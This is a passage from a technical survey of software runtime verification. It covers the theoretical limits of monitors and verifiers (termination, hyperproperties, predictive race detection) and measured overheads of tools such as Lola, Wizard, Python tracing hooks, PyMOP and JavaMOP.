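These classifications assume that the monitor observes every relevant event and that anything could happen next. Bollig examines monitoring without those assumptions. In one of his examples, the system always produces either an error or a recovery signal, never both. When the monitor receives the recovery signal, it can use this fact to confirm that no error will ever occur, which it could not do without information about the system.

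In other examples, the monitor cannot observe the error directly. If a visible signal eventually follows every error and never appears without one, the monitor can infer the error from the signal, though possibly after a very long delay. If runs with and without the error look identical, no monitor can detect it.

### Programs that may never finish

Termination has the form F p, so a monitor can confirm it when the program finishes but can't refute it by waiting. Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025), in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, faced this problem when they executed three million random programs and compared the results with those of Boogie, the verifier to which Dafny passes its programs. They stopped each execution after 100,000 steps. One of their examples counts to a million and then fails an assertion. The step limit stops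 it before the failure, and until then it behaves just like a program that counts forever.

They could identify many infinite loops by checking whether the program's entire state, including the code still to be executed, had occurred before. Because their programs were deterministic, a repeated state meant that the program would repeat forever. An ordinary monitor can rarely do this. As Bauer and colleagues point out, it usually observes only some of the variables, and the others may have changed.

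A proof can establish termination, but only if the verifier checks for it. Boogie doesn't, and it accepts a program with an endless loop before `assert false` because no execution reaches the assertion. For the same reason, a version of `transfer` that loops forever would satisfy even a postcondition that requires the money to move. Dafny adds its own termination checks.

### Rules that compare several runs

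Some important rules can't be broken by any single run. Suppose the bank declines transfers to any account that holds more than 10,000. A customer who sends 1 to a neighbour and sees "declined" has learned something about the neighbour's balance. Neither "declined" nor "accepted" is wrong in itself, so the leak shows only when two runs with the same request produce different replies because the neighbour's balance differs.

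The bank wants a customer to get the same replies in any two runs that differ only in balances that customer may not see. This rule is a *hyperproperty*, a condition that relates several executions. A verifier can prove such a rule by analysing two copies of the function side by side, with the same request but different hidden balances. For this bank, the proof would fail where the code tests whether the balance exceeds 10,000.

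A monitor would have to store past runs and compare them. This could expose the leak only if both of the runs that together reveal it took place. The monitor would also have many pairs to compare, about 450 million for 30,000 runs. Bollig notes that researchers have developed monitoring techniques for HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can express such rules.

He also covers a related requirement called opacity, under which an observer must never be able to conclude that a secret event has happened. Suppose the secret event is a fraud check that delays the bank's reply by one second. A slow reply reveals the check unless something else, such as the network, sometimes causes the same delay. A recording of the slow reply would be identical either way, so the monitor would also need information about what other runs the bank's system can produce.

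### Faults in another order of the same events

In a program with several threads, a monitor can sometimes find a fault that didn't occur in the run it observed. Suppose A holds 100, B holds 50 and C holds nothing. One thread sends 30 from A to B, and another sends 20 from A to C. If the first thread finishes before the second starts, the balances end up at 50, 80 and 20. The sum is still 150, so the monitor reports no violation.

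With no lock, both threads could have read A's balance while it was 100. The first would then write 70 to A and the second would overwrite it with 80. The final balances would be 80, 80 and 20, which add up to 180.

*Predictive analysis* looks for such possibilities in the recorded trace. It keeps each thread's events in order, allows only orders that the locks permit, and works out which other orders every program that could have produced this trace could also produce. In this example, it finds that the first thread's write to A and the second thread's read of A could have happened in either order. This is a *data race*, meaning that two threads access the same data without coordination and at least one of them writes. The analysis reports the race even though the observed run was correct. It may not predict the sum of 180, because that depends on what the code does with the values it reads.

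The methods differ in how many orders they consider. A common approach treats one event as "happening before" another if they are in the same thread or if a lock passed from the first event's thread to the second's. It reports conflicting accesses that this relation leaves unordered. This is fast enough to use while the program runs, but it can miss races. Suppose the first thread writes to A without a lock and then briefly takes a lock to record a log entry. The second thread then takes the same lock for its own log entry and reads A afterward. Because the lock passed from the first thread to the second, the method considers the write and the read to be ordered. But if the second thread had taken the lock first, it could have read A before the write.

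More thorough methods try swapping the two locked sections and find this race. Some encode the possible orders as a formula for an SMT solver, but the time required can grow exponentially with the length of the trace, so in practice they analyse the trace in segments. A faster method checks only whether a common lock protects every access to a given piece of data. It can raise false alarms, such as when one thread writes the data before starting the thread that reads it.

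Predictive analysis reorders events that the monitor recorded. If nobody has transferred money from an account to itself, no reordering will contain such a transfer, and the original fault in `transfer` goes undetected.

### Correct programs that a verifier rejects

Proof is also limited, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. Suppose we add a final statement to any program that doesn't touch the bank's balances, and that statement sets one of them to −1. The new program breaks the rule against negative balances exactly when the original program finishes. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

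A verifier that never accepts an incorrect program must therefore reject some correct ones or fail to give an answer. Losavio and colleagues measured how often Boogie does this. Boogie rejected 65,347, or about 20%, of the roughly 331,000 random programs that ran without a failed assertion. It accepted none of the roughly 667,000 programs that failed an assertion.

The 20% figure is weak evidence about ordinary software, because almost 98% of those correct programs were correct only by entering an infinite loop before any assertion could fail. Among the 7,330 that finished normally, Boogie rejected 349, or just under 5%.

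Many rejections occur because the verifier lacks an adequate loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first repetition and that each repetition preserves. The verifier needs one because it can't follow a loop through every possible number of repetitions. After the loop, it can use only what the invariant and the loop's exit condition imply about the variables the loop changed. If the bank processes a list of transfers in a loop, someone has to state that the balances sum to S before and after each transfer, even if this seems obvious. A monitor doesn't need this invariant because it can add up the balances at the end.

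The random programs had no loop invariants. When Losavio and colleagues turned on Boogie's option to infer them, about 23% of the wrongful rejections remained. They also inspected 40 of the wrongly rejected programs by hand. Missing invariants couldn't explain 23 of these rejections, because the failing assertion was in code that could never run. Turning on inference made Boogie accept one such program, but adding statements after the assertion made Boogie reject it again.

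A developer therefore can't tell from a rejection whether the program is wrong or the proof is incomplete. For example, a verifier may reject the repaired `transfer` as well as the faulty one until someone supplies a lemma stating that changing one entry in a table changes the table's sum by the same amount.

If a monitor and its instrumentation work correctly, a reported violation means that the program reached the reported state. The developer has an actual account, amount and sequence of events to investigate. The monitor also checks the integers that the machine uses, unlike the earlier proof of the absolute-value function.

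## The cost of a single check in timing experiments

A proof costs nothing at runtime, whereas a monitor uses time on every run. If the monitor is synchronous, so that the program waits for each check, the cost is:

added time = number of events × (cost of observing one event + cost of evaluating the check)

Observing means getting an event to the monitor, which includes interrupting the program, passing control and fetching the data the rule uses. Evaluating is the check itself, such as adding up the balances and comparing the result with the stored sum. An asynchronous monitor can evaluate the rule on another processor core, but the program still has to record each event.

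### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A program executes ten million statements at 50 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) each, so it takes 0.5 seconds without a monitor.

| Monitor | Events | Cost per event | Added time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted, on every statement | 10 million | 500 ns | 5 s | 11 |
| Compiled, on every statement | 10 million | 6 ns | 0.06 s | 1.12 |
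| Interpreted, on one statement in twenty | 500,000 | 500 ns | 0.25 s | 1.5 |

The slowdown equals 1 plus the time spent checking each event divided by the time the program spends on its own work between events. In the last row, the check takes 500 ns and the twenty statements between events take 1,000 ns, so the slowdown is 1 + 500/1,000 = 1.5. A 500 ns check would be unnoticeable in a program that waits ten milliseconds for a database between events.

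How much time a team can save depends on how the 500 ns are split between observing the program and evaluating the check. Suppose observing takes 450 ns and evaluating takes 50 ns. Compiling the check to run in 1 ns would still leave a slowdown of about 10. Evaluating only one event in twenty would help just as little if the instrumentation still interrupted the program for all twenty. To reduce the slowdown to 1.5, the other nineteen statements must run without instrumentation.

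### The same rule, interpreted and compiled

*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) compares an interpreted monitor with a compiled one. Lola is a monitoring language that, like Copilot, describes streams of values. One specification in the paper raises an alarm when three consecutive readings of a drone's altitude are all below 200 or all above 600. On a 3.1 GHz dual-core Intel i5 with randomly generated readings, the interpreter took 438 ns per event (about 1,360 clock cycles), averaged over ten runs. The version compiled to Rust took 6.2 ns (about 19 cycles), roughly 70 times less.

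The second specification monitors a server's network traffic. It has six output streams instead of two, and one of its alarms sounds when the server closes more connections than it has opened. The compiled version took 63.4 ns per event. The paper gives the interpreter's time as "1,535μs". If the comma is a decimal mark, the interpreter took 1.535 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second), about 24 times as long as the compiled version. If the comma separates thousands, it took over 1.5 milliseconds, about 24,000 times as long. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the results for the two specifications as similar, which fits only the smaller value. The paper uses a point in its other decimals, so the unit may be wrong instead, but 1,535 ns also equals 1.535 µs.

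The gap arises because an interpreter repeats the same decisions at every event. An interpreted monitor typically stores the specification as a tree of operations. To evaluate "altitude < 200", it reads a node, identifies it as a comparison, looks up where the current altitude is stored, fetches the 200, picks the comparison for that type of number and stores the result. The altitude specification has six such comparisons, and the interpreter repeats these steps for each one whenever a reading arrives.

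The compiler makes these decisions once, before the monitor starts. It turns each comparison in the specification into an ordinary Rust comparison. It also works out how many past readings the rule needs and reserves a fixed array for them, so the monitor never allocates memory while it runs. At the first event there is no previous altitude, so Lola substitutes a default value. The compiler generates separate code for the first few events and the last ones, so the main loop doesn't have to test whether the readings it uses exist.

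These timings leave out most of the time needed for observation, because the readings were synthetic and no running program had to stop and report them. They also cover only two specifications. Compiling takes extra time once, but a long-running monitor soon makes up for it. Even if compilation took ten seconds, saving 432 ns per event would recover that time after about 23 million events.

### Why a slow program makes a monitor look cheap

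The monitored program's speed affects the slowdown as much as the monitor's speed does. Titzer, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Flexible Non-intrusive Dynamic Instrumentation for WebAssembly*, using an engine called Wizard. Wizard runs WebAssembly, a low-level bytecode to which compilers can translate many languages. It can execute a program with an interpreter or with a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns the bytecode into machine code shortly before it runs. The monitors are compiled code in both cases, so this experiment, unlike the Lola experiment, changes how the program runs.

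The experiments tested two monitors on three collections of benchmark programs. The branch monitor records which way the program goes at each branch, and the hotness monitor counts every executed instruction. Neither checks an invariant, but both observe events and do a little work at each one. The table gives the range of slowdowns across the programs. "Inlined" means that the JIT compiler builds some of the monitor's work directly into the program's machine code.

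| Monitor | Interpreter | JIT compiler | JIT compiler, inlined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1.0–2.2 | 1.0–16.6 | 1.0–2.8 |
| Hotness | 7.0–13.5 | 7.0–134 | 2.2–7.7 |

The branch monitor added a mean of 2.6 seconds in the interpreter and 2.3 seconds under the ordinary JIT compiler. These ratios are far lower for the interpreter mainly because it takes much longer to run the program without the monitor. Titzer and colleagues add that compiled code has to save more of its state before it hands control to the monitor.

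Suppose a monitor adds 2.4 seconds to a program that takes 20 seconds in an interpreter and 1 second as compiled code. The slowdown is a factor of 1.12 for the interpreted program and 3.4 for the compiled one, but their total running times are 22.4 and 3.4 seconds. Someone who chose the interpreter for its lower slowdown would wait more than six times as long. A slowdown factor is therefore of little use for judging how much time a monitor adds without the program's own running time.

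To find out where the added time went, Titzer and colleagues ran each program without a monitor, with a monitor that did nothing when called, and with the real monitor. For the branch monitor under the ordinary JIT compiler, most of the added time went into the monitor's own code, which had to build an object to read the program's state. For the hotness monitor, most of it went into switching between the program and the monitor, because the monitor only added 1 to a counter at each event. Inlining replaced that switch with a single instruction, which explains why the worst slowdown fell from 134x to 7.7x.

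The experiment also confirms that a monitor saves little time by ignoring events it has already received. The slowdown in the interpreter was between 7.7 and 16.4 when the branch monitor received every instruction and picked out the branches itself, and between 1.0 and 2.2 when only the branches triggered the monitor.

A hook can add a lot of overhead even when the monitoring code is compiled. Titzer and colleagues wrote a monitor in C that used the Java virtual machine's own interface to count method entries in Richards, a benchmark made up largely of calls. They report an overhead of 50 to 100 times, compared with 2.5 to 3 times for a similar monitor on the WebAssembly version in Wizard. Richards is an extreme case, but the result qualifies the general view of Ahrendt and colleagues that hooks in the execution environment typically have the least overhead.

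### What Python's hooks cost

A Python monitor like the one for the bank's function boundaries spends time running both a hook and interpreted checking code. In *Advanced Python Performance Monitoring with Score-P*, Gocht, Schöne and Frenzel (2020) timed the older hook, `sys.settrace`, on a loop that repeatedly adds 1 to a number. They used Intel Xeon E5-2680 v3 processors and repeated each experiment 51 times. They don't give the Python version, but they cite the documentation for Python 3.7.

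*New Low-Impact Monitoring API in Python 3.12* (2024), from JetBrains, the company behind the PyCharm programming environment, reports a similar experiment with a loop that runs ten million times. The release notes *Python: tprof 1.3.0* (2026) give the overhead of timing calls to a trivial function in Python 3.13 with the tprof profiler, which uses the newer hook, `sys.monitoring`. Neither source specifies the hardware.

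| Experiment | Hook | Without hook | With hook | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gocht and colleagues, one pass of a loop | `sys.settrace` | 170 ns | 980 ns | 810 ns |
| JetBrains, one pass of a loop | `sys.settrace` | 28 ns | 548 ns | 520 ns |
| *Python: tprof 1.3.0*, one call, old version | `sys.monitoring` | 30 ns | 469 ns | 439 ns |
| *Python: tprof 1.3.0*, one call, new version | `sys.monitoring` | 29 ns | 170 ns | 141 ns |

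The loop in the first row executes two lines per pass, so the hook added about 400 ns per line. For the second row, JetBrains counts 300,000 callbacks for every 100,000 passes, which gives 173 ns per callback. But the loop as printed executes only two lines on almost every pass, and 200,000 callbacks would give 260 ns each.

The slowdown ratios in these two rows are misleading. The ratio is about 6 in the first row and 20 in the second, even though the hook added less time per pass in the second. The second ratio is higher because the unmonitored loop ran six times faster there.

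JetBrains found that the same loop took no measurable extra time with `sys.monitoring`, but it had configured the new hook to report only exceptions. The function raised one exception per call, so the new hook made 100 callbacks in the whole experiment, while the old one had made at least 20 million. The time saved came from having fewer events, so the experiment doesn't show how long each callback takes. In another experiment, PyCharm's debugger ran a short test 1,000 times, which took 4.41 seconds with the old hook and 4.60 with the new one. The new hook was clearly faster only when the debugger also had to stop at failed tests, taking 4.98 seconds compared with 8.85 for the old one.

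A monitor that checks an invariant at every line can't avoid line events. Shannon, quoted by JetBrains, predicted that `sys.monitoring` would handle these events faster than the old hook, "but not by that much", because the callbacks themselves take most of the time. According to the announcement *Coverage.py with sys.monitoring* (2023), the new hook should reduce Coverage.py's overhead, often to below 5%. That figure doesn't apply to invariant checking, because a coverage tool needs to see each line only once.

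The two tprof rows show how much the callback's implementation affects the added time per monitored call. That time fell by about two thirds when the developer moved the profiler's bookkeeping from Python objects to C data structures. The new version also turns events off for functions that the user hasn't selected. Calls to those functions used to take an extra 410 ns each and now run at full speed.

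Observing a Python program slows it down even when the tracer is written in C. *SlipCover* (2023) tested a tracer that used Python's C interface and recorded nothing. It still had between 42% and 99% of the overhead of the complete coverage tool, with a median of 63%. If a check is as light as marking a line as executed, eliminating its evaluation time would typically save less than half of the added time.

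Monitoring slows a program much more if the monitor also saves the program's variables. Doderlein and colleagues timed their recorder on 164 small programming problems from HumanEval, a collection designed to test language models. The average time per problem was 1.03 milliseconds without the recorder, 3.03 when it saved the state once per function call and 40.8 when it did so at every line. With line-by-line recording, 36 problems failed because they exceeded a limit of 180 seconds. An invariant monitor would usually add less time, since it reads fewer variables and doesn't have to write them to a database.

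Two older studies of Mercury, a logic programming language, found a similar pattern. *Collecting Graphical Abstract Views of Mercury Program Executions* measured a slowdown by a factor of about 2 when the tracing system left out events inside procedures, and about 4 when it included them. *Generic and Efficient Program Monitoring by trace analysis* lists a call's arguments as one of the two slowest things to fetch at an event, because they can be very large data structures.

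### Checks that grow with the data

Each check so far has taken a fixed amount of time, but the bank's simple monitor reads every balance twice per transfer. If reading one balance takes 10 ns, the two sums take 20 µs per transfer for a bank with 1,000 accounts. With a million accounts they take 20 ms, which limits the bank to 50 transfers per second on one processor core. Compiling the monitor would make each addition faster, but the time per transfer would still grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

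A running total avoids this. The monitor adds up the balances once when the program starts, and the instrumentation then adjusts the total at every write:

```
write(account, new):
    total = total + new - bal[account]
    bal[account] = new
```

The monitor stores `total` at the start of `transfer` and compares it with the new value at the return. For example, if A holds 100 and B holds 50, the total starts at 150. When the faulty version of `transfer` sends 30 from A to A, the first write lowers A to 70 and the total to 120. The second raises A to 130 and the total to 120 + 130 − 70 = 180. The monitor reports the violation after two small updates and one comparison, regardless of how many accounts the bank has.

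The rule against negative balances has a similar shortcut. If no balance was negative before a write, the monitor only has to check the new value, because the write didn't change any of the others.

To keep a running total, the monitor must observe every write to the table, whereas the full sum needed only the start and the return of `transfer`. If a library changes a balance without producing an event, the running total will be wrong from then on, and the monitor may miss a change that the full sum would have caught. A bank could use the running total during the day and add up all the balances each night to check it.

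Some invariants are harder to update in this way. To check directly that a red-black tree has the same number of black nodes on every path, a monitor has to visit the whole tree. Inserting 100,000 keys into an empty tree takes fewer than two million steps, because each insertion follows a single path. Checking the whole tree after each insertion means visiting about five billion nodes. The slowdown would be hard to notice in a test with only 50 keys.

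### Bounds on the growth, from the program text

Static analysis can find this kind of growth before anyone runs the program. *An Approach to Static Performance Guarantees for Programs with Run-time Checks* (Klemen, Stulova and colleagues, 2018) presents such an analysis for Ciao, a language in the Prolog family whose assertions can serve as runtime checks. The analysis derives one formula for the number of resolution steps (the basic steps of a Prolog computation) that a program takes with its checks, and another for the number it takes without them. Both formulas are functions of the input size.

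Their main example reverses a list by reversing everything after the first element and then appending that element at the end. Let C(L) be the number of steps for a list of length L. An empty list takes one step, so C(0) = 1. A longer list takes one step for the call, C(L − 1) steps to reverse the rest and L steps to walk to the end of the result and append the element:

C(L) = C(L − 1) + L + 1, so C(L) = ½L² + 1½L + 1.

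When the program checks all its assertions at runtime, each call to the appending function checks three times that something is a list, and each check traverses the whole list. The function calls itself once for every element it passes. The number of calls grows with L² and the length of each traversal grows with L, so the total work grows with L³. The analysis gives an exact total of ½L³ + 7L² + 14½L + 8.

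Klemen and colleagues then used static analysis to remove every check that it could prove would always succeed. Only the check on the list that an outside caller passes in remained, and the formula became ½L² + 2½L + 7. Putting numbers into the three formulas gives the following steps, with the ratio to the unchecked program in brackets:

| Length of list | No checks | All checks | Caller's input only |
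|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 1,353 (20.5) | 82 (1.24) |
| 100 | 5,151 | 571,458 (111) | 5,257 (1.02) |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 507,014,508 (1,011) | 502,507 (1.002) |

A timing experiment on lists of ten elements would have measured a ratio of about 20 and missed the ratio of 1,011 at a thousand elements. The formulas cover every length. A programmer can also specify an acceptable overhead, and the tool tries to prove that the checks stay within it. The tool may prove this, find that the checks exceed the limit, determine the input sizes for which they comply, or fail to decide.

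Klemen and colleagues applied this to eight small programs, requiring that the checks not make the amount of computation grow faster than in the unchecked program. With all checks on, all eight programs failed the requirement. After static analysis removed the checks it could prove would always pass, six met it. One of the two exceptions looks up values in a binary search tree. The analysis couldn't prove that the tree was in order, so the program still had to check every node once, while a lookup follows a single path. In a balanced tree with a million nodes, the program checks all million for a lookup that visits about twenty.

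The formulas matched the measured number of steps exactly for four of the eight programs, but the upper bound for insertion into an ordered list with all checks on was off by almost 100% on average. The formulas count steps rather than seconds, so a team that wants to know whether a check fits a time limit still has to measure how long a step takes on its own machine.

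## The slowdown of whole programs in large-scale measurements

Two studies measured how much a monitor slows ordinary projects, which timing experiments on small programs can't show. One study used Python projects and the other Java projects, with well over a thousand open-source projects in each. Both timed each project's existing tests with and without a monitor. The monitors checked rules about the correct use of libraries, such as closing a file after opening it, so the same rules apply to every project. Rules like the bank's constant sum would have to be written separately for each program.

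### 73 rules on 1,463 Python projects

In *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) present PyMOP, a monitor that plugs into the testing framework pytest. They searched documentation for words such as "must", "should" and "only" and turned what they found into 73 specifications, 55 for Python itself and 18 for other libraries, such as TensorFlow. One requires a program to sort a list before running a binary search on it. Another forbids checking whether a file is readable and then opening it, because an attacker could swap the file between the two steps. The experiment covered 290,133 tests, and each run checked all 73 specifications at once.

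PyMOP uses trace slicing, which keeps a separate automaton for each object. This gets harder when a rule relates several objects, as 12 of the 73 rules do. For example, one of them forbids changing a dictionary while an iterator (an object that steps through its entries) is still in use. When the dictionary changes, the monitor has to find the automaton for every iterator over that dictionary.

The paper compares four algorithms, B, C, C+ and D, that do this while the program runs. B searches through every combination of objects encountered so far. C looks up the matching combinations in an index. C+ also waits for an event that can start a violation before it creates an automaton. D analyses each rule in advance to avoid creating automata that could never reach a verdict.

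D finished on all 1,463 projects. The other three exceeded the limit of four hours or 15 GB of memory on some projects, so the table covers the 1,437 on which all four succeeded.

| Algorithm | Median slowdown | Mean slowdown | Maximum slowdown | Projects on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.08 | 33.96 | 5,500 | 5 |
| C | 6.61 | 17.15 | 879 | 141 |
| C+ | 6.60 | 16.70 | 880 | 295 |
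| D | 5.78 | 12.33 | 849 | 996 |

The paper defines these figures as the running time with the monitor divided by the running time without it. The smallest ratio for D is 0.18, which would mean that a project ran faster with the monitor, but the smallest "absolute" overhead is 0.55 seconds, which would mean that every project ran slower. Either the absolute figures are total running times, or the ratios include only the added time and every slowdown in the table should be higher by 1.

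Shen and colleagues also sorted the projects by slowdown and divided them into ten equal groups. In the three groups with the lowest slowdowns, all four algorithms took about the same time. From the fourth group on, B was slower than the others. D was visibly faster than C and C+ only in the last two groups, which contain the 287 projects with the highest slowdowns.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

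A few extreme projects pull the mean up. With B, one project's slowdown of 5,500 adds 3.8 to the mean of all 1,437 projects but hardly affects the median.

Short tests also produce high ratios. Half of the Python projects finish their tests in about 1.1 seconds or less without a monitor. If a monitor takes five seconds to set up, a one-second test run has a slowdown of at least 6, although the developer waits only five seconds longer. The same five seconds would be hard to notice in a ten-minute test run.

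The slowdowns measured in Java have a similar distribution. In *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, Guan and Legunsen (2024) monitored 182,547 tests in 1,544 projects against 160 specifications, using JavaMOP, which implements algorithm D. The median slowdown was 7.9, the mean was 23.6 and the maximum was 5,003.

Monitoring added 18.9 seconds for the median project and 249 seconds on average. One project, whose tests normally take 47 seconds, needed an extra 28.7 hours, which was more than a quarter of the total time added in the study.

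Monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds in 632 of the 1,544 projects (40.9%). Earlier researchers had called a delay of that length acceptable during testing, though it may be too long for a developer who runs the tests every few minutes. Another 19 projects took between ten minutes and an hour longer, and 12 took at least an hour longer. Running every project's tests once took about 3.5 hours without the monitor and 110 hours with it.

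These figures describe projects on which JavaMOP works. Guan and Legunsen started with 7,533 projects and excluded many, including 2,001 on which the tool failed or found no events to monitor.

### Instrumentation often takes longer than checking

The formula for added time in the previous section covers only the time spent at each event. A tool also has to instrument the program before the first event. JavaMOP does this every time the tests start, as Java loads the program's code.

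Guan and Legunsen profiled 1,525 projects and found that this step took 60.5% of the total running time. Handling events and automata took 15.5%, waiting for locks took 9.3% and the projects' own code took 9.8%. This helps explain why the number of events predicted the added time poorly, with a correlation of 0.10 across all projects and 0.44 without outliers. Checking took the most time only in the slowest few per cent of projects. In the project that needed an extra 28.7 hours, checking a single rule took a day.

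Guan and Legunsen also tried instrumenting the code before running the tests, to see how much this could speed up testing. It worked on 1,279 projects, and their timings exclude the time spent on this advance instrumentation. The table gives the mean slowdown for ten equal groups of projects, ordered by how much time monitoring originally added.

| Group | Instrumented at each start | Instrumented in advance |
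|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 4.78 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 6.80 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 9.06 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 12.50 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 18.23 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 25.79 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 37.41 | 13.88 |

The mean over all ten groups falls from 12.3 to 2.6. But instrumenting the libraries took so long that the whole process would be too slow for a team that tests every change. The experiment also left out the 12 projects with more than an hour of added time and 253 others in which advance instrumentation failed.

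A server that runs for months is instrumented only once, at startup, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to its slowdown. It is still only a rough guide, because tests call many functions a few times each, while a server may handle the same kind of request all day.

### Three ways to instrument Python

Shen and colleagues tried three kinds of instrumentation. Monkey patching, which replaces library functions with wrappers while the program runs, took about half a second per project. It can't replace the methods of Python's built-in types, such as lists, but an extension that modifies Python's internal C structures can, and it took no longer. The third kind combines monkey patching with rewriting the program's syntax tree, a structured form of its source code. It took 7.5 seconds on average and up to 104 seconds, and it failed on 239 projects.

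Ordinary monkey patching led to 742 reported violations, the syntax-tree method to 4,932 and the C-level extension to 5,813. A team that used only ordinary patching would therefore have missed most of the violations, and its clean test runs would have been much weaker evidence that the code satisfied the invariants.

The choice of instrumentation also explains most of PyMOP's advantage over DynaPyt and DyLin, which rewrite a Python program's source code to analyse it as it runs. The comparison used 22 rules and the 840 projects on which every configuration worked. The table gives total times in seconds.

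| Tool | Code monitored | Instrumentation | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyMOP | project, libraries and Python itself | 590 | 8,430 | 9,020 |
| DyLin | project | 29,369 | 6,848 | 36,217 |
| DynaPyt | project | 29,382 | 9,003 | 38,385 |
| DynaPyt | project and libraries | about 2 million | 34,047 | about 2 million |

PyMOP took about a quarter of the time that DyLin and DynaPyt took on the projects' own code, even though it monitored more. DyLin spent less time on the monitoring itself, but it had less code to cover. The paper's most striking figure, that PyMOP is up to 1,168 times faster, comes from comparing it with DynaPyt on libraries. DynaPyt's developers had evaluated the tool only on projects' own code, and Shen and colleagues added the library support with advice from those developers.

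None of the tools found every violation. PyMOP missed events that occurred before pytest had loaded it, while DynaPyt and DyLin had a bug that kept them from recording some violations.

*PyMOP* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper on a later version of the tool, names high instrumentation overhead as a main cause of slowdowns in Python. This explanation fits DynaPyt and DyLin well but PyMOP less well, since instrumentation took only about 7% of PyMOP's time in the 2025 comparison.

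### What the violations were worth

A slow test run may be worthwhile if it finds bugs. Shen and colleagues inspected 240 distinct violations from 109 projects. They judged 121 (50.4%) to be real bugs and 103 (42.9%) to be false alarms, and couldn't classify the other 16. They reported 93 of the bugs. Developers confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12, leaving 37 undecided. Of the 28 bugs they didn't report, ten were cases where the code broke the rule on purpose, for instance to test error handling, and six were cases where a fix would have made no difference. The 2026 paper on PyMOP raises the count to 156 bugs, 84 of which developers had confirmed or fixed.

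Many of these bugs were minor. Of the 93 reports, 37 concerned programs that search for a key in a list, which is slower than using a set but gives the same answer. Another 20 concerned random-number generators without a fixed seed, which makes results hard to reproduce. A more serious bug was in mycli, a popular command-line client for MySQL databases. The program checked whether it had permission to read a password file before opening the file, which is the security hole described above. Its developers accepted a fix.

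Inspecting, fixing and reporting the violations took about 200 hours, or roughly four and a half hours for each bug that developers confirmed or fixed. In a typical project, where monitoring adds a few seconds to a test run, the time people spend on violations is likely to cost more than the extra computing time.

The false alarms show that a rule may forbid something harmless. If the bank allowed overdrafts, the invariant "no balance is negative" would raise alarms about valid transfers. A static verifier with the same rule would reject the code that makes those transfers.

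Some of the 103 false alarms came from rules that were too strict. For example, one rule requires a program to shut down a network connection before closing it, which some custom connections don't need. Others came from rules that didn't matter in context, such as fixing a random seed in a program whose results nobody needs to reproduce. In the remaining cases, the monitor missed events, such as a library's use of a file, and so reported a violation that didn't happen.

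False alarms have been more common in Java. In *How Good are the Specs?* (2016), Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues monitored 182 handwritten and 17 automatically generated specifications in 200 projects, with an average slowdown below 4.3. Shen and colleagues put the false-alarm rate in this line of research at about 90%. At an hour per inspection, their upper estimate, a developer would spend ten hours for every real bug. Their own false-alarm rate was 43%, but they chose which violations to inspect, so the rate among all of PyMOP's reports could be different.

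*How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs?* adds that a useful specification must also capture mistakes developers commonly make. People probably wrote most of the code in these studies, since the average project was 5.3 years old in the Python study and 8.9 in the Java study. If AI models make different mistakes when they use libraries, the same rules could find more or fewer bugs in their code.

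### Monitoring only what changed

Developers usually rerun their tests after each change. Yorihiro, Jiang and colleagues built eMOP, a tool that saves monitoring time by working out which code a change may affect and checking only the rules related to that code. On 676 versions of 21 Java projects, it was up to 8.4 times faster than monitoring everything again. It also showed up to 31.3 times fewer violations, which reduces the time people spend inspecting them. But its fastest settings ignore libraries and some of the affected code, so they can miss new violations.

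Instrumentation takes most of the time in most Java projects. *Instrumentation-Driven Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification* (Guan and Legunsen, 2025) presents iMOP, a tool that keeps the instrumented files and redoes only those that have changed. On 35 projects where instrumentation took especially long, this was up to 4.53 times faster than a recent technique that selects rules. It misses no new violations as long as the tests behave the same way every time. Projects where instrumentation took a smaller share of the time gained little, and some became slower.

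Running fewer tests also saves time. Jiang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analyses for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification*, combined their tool FineMOP with regression test selection, which runs only the tests that a change could affect. The combination was faster than either method alone.

### Removing repeated traces

The Java study collected 3.4 billion traces, and 99.87% of them repeated an earlier one, with the same events in the same order from the same lines of code. For a rule about the order of library calls, a repeated trace gets the same verdict as the earlier one. A monitor that skipped every repeated trace would still have to process 39% of the events.

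*Faster Explicit-Trace Monitoring-Oriented Programming for Runtime Verification of Software Tests* (Guan, d'Amorim and Legunsen, 2025) builds on this with LazyMOP, which stores each distinct trace once and checks them all just before the tests end. LazyMOP was on average 1.9 times, and at most 4.9 times, faster than TraceMOP, an earlier tool that also stores traces.

That average comes from 179 projects chosen because LazyMOP was clearly faster on them. LazyMOP and TraceMOP finished within five seconds of each other on 1,233 of the 1,432 initial projects, and TraceMOP was clearly faster on another 20. LazyMOP was faster than JavaMOP, which doesn't store traces, on only 33 projects. But a stored trace shows the steps that led to a violation, while JavaMOP reports only the line where it occurred.

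An extension called LazyMOP<sup>e</sup> avoids producing many of the repeated traces. If a method always produced the same trace for a rule in one version of a program, and a change doesn't affect that method, the extension monitors only the first call to it in the next version. This made it up to 3.9 times faster than LazyMOP.

### Choosing an algorithm for each project

No algorithm in the PyMOP study was fastest on every project, but choosing the best one for each would rarely help much. B, C and D were within two seconds of each other on 849 of the 1,437 projects. Of the rest, D was fastest on 542 and B or C on only 46. D is therefore a sensible default, and Shen and colleagues leave predicting the exceptions to future research.

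### From library rules to a program's own invariants

Skipping repeated traces would be a mistake for the bank. A transfer from A to B and a transfer from A to itself execute the same four statements in the same order, so LazyMOP would treat them as the same trace, even though only the self-transfer breaks the sum. Guan and colleagues limit their claim to tests of rules about library use and say a monitor in production still has to check repeated traces.

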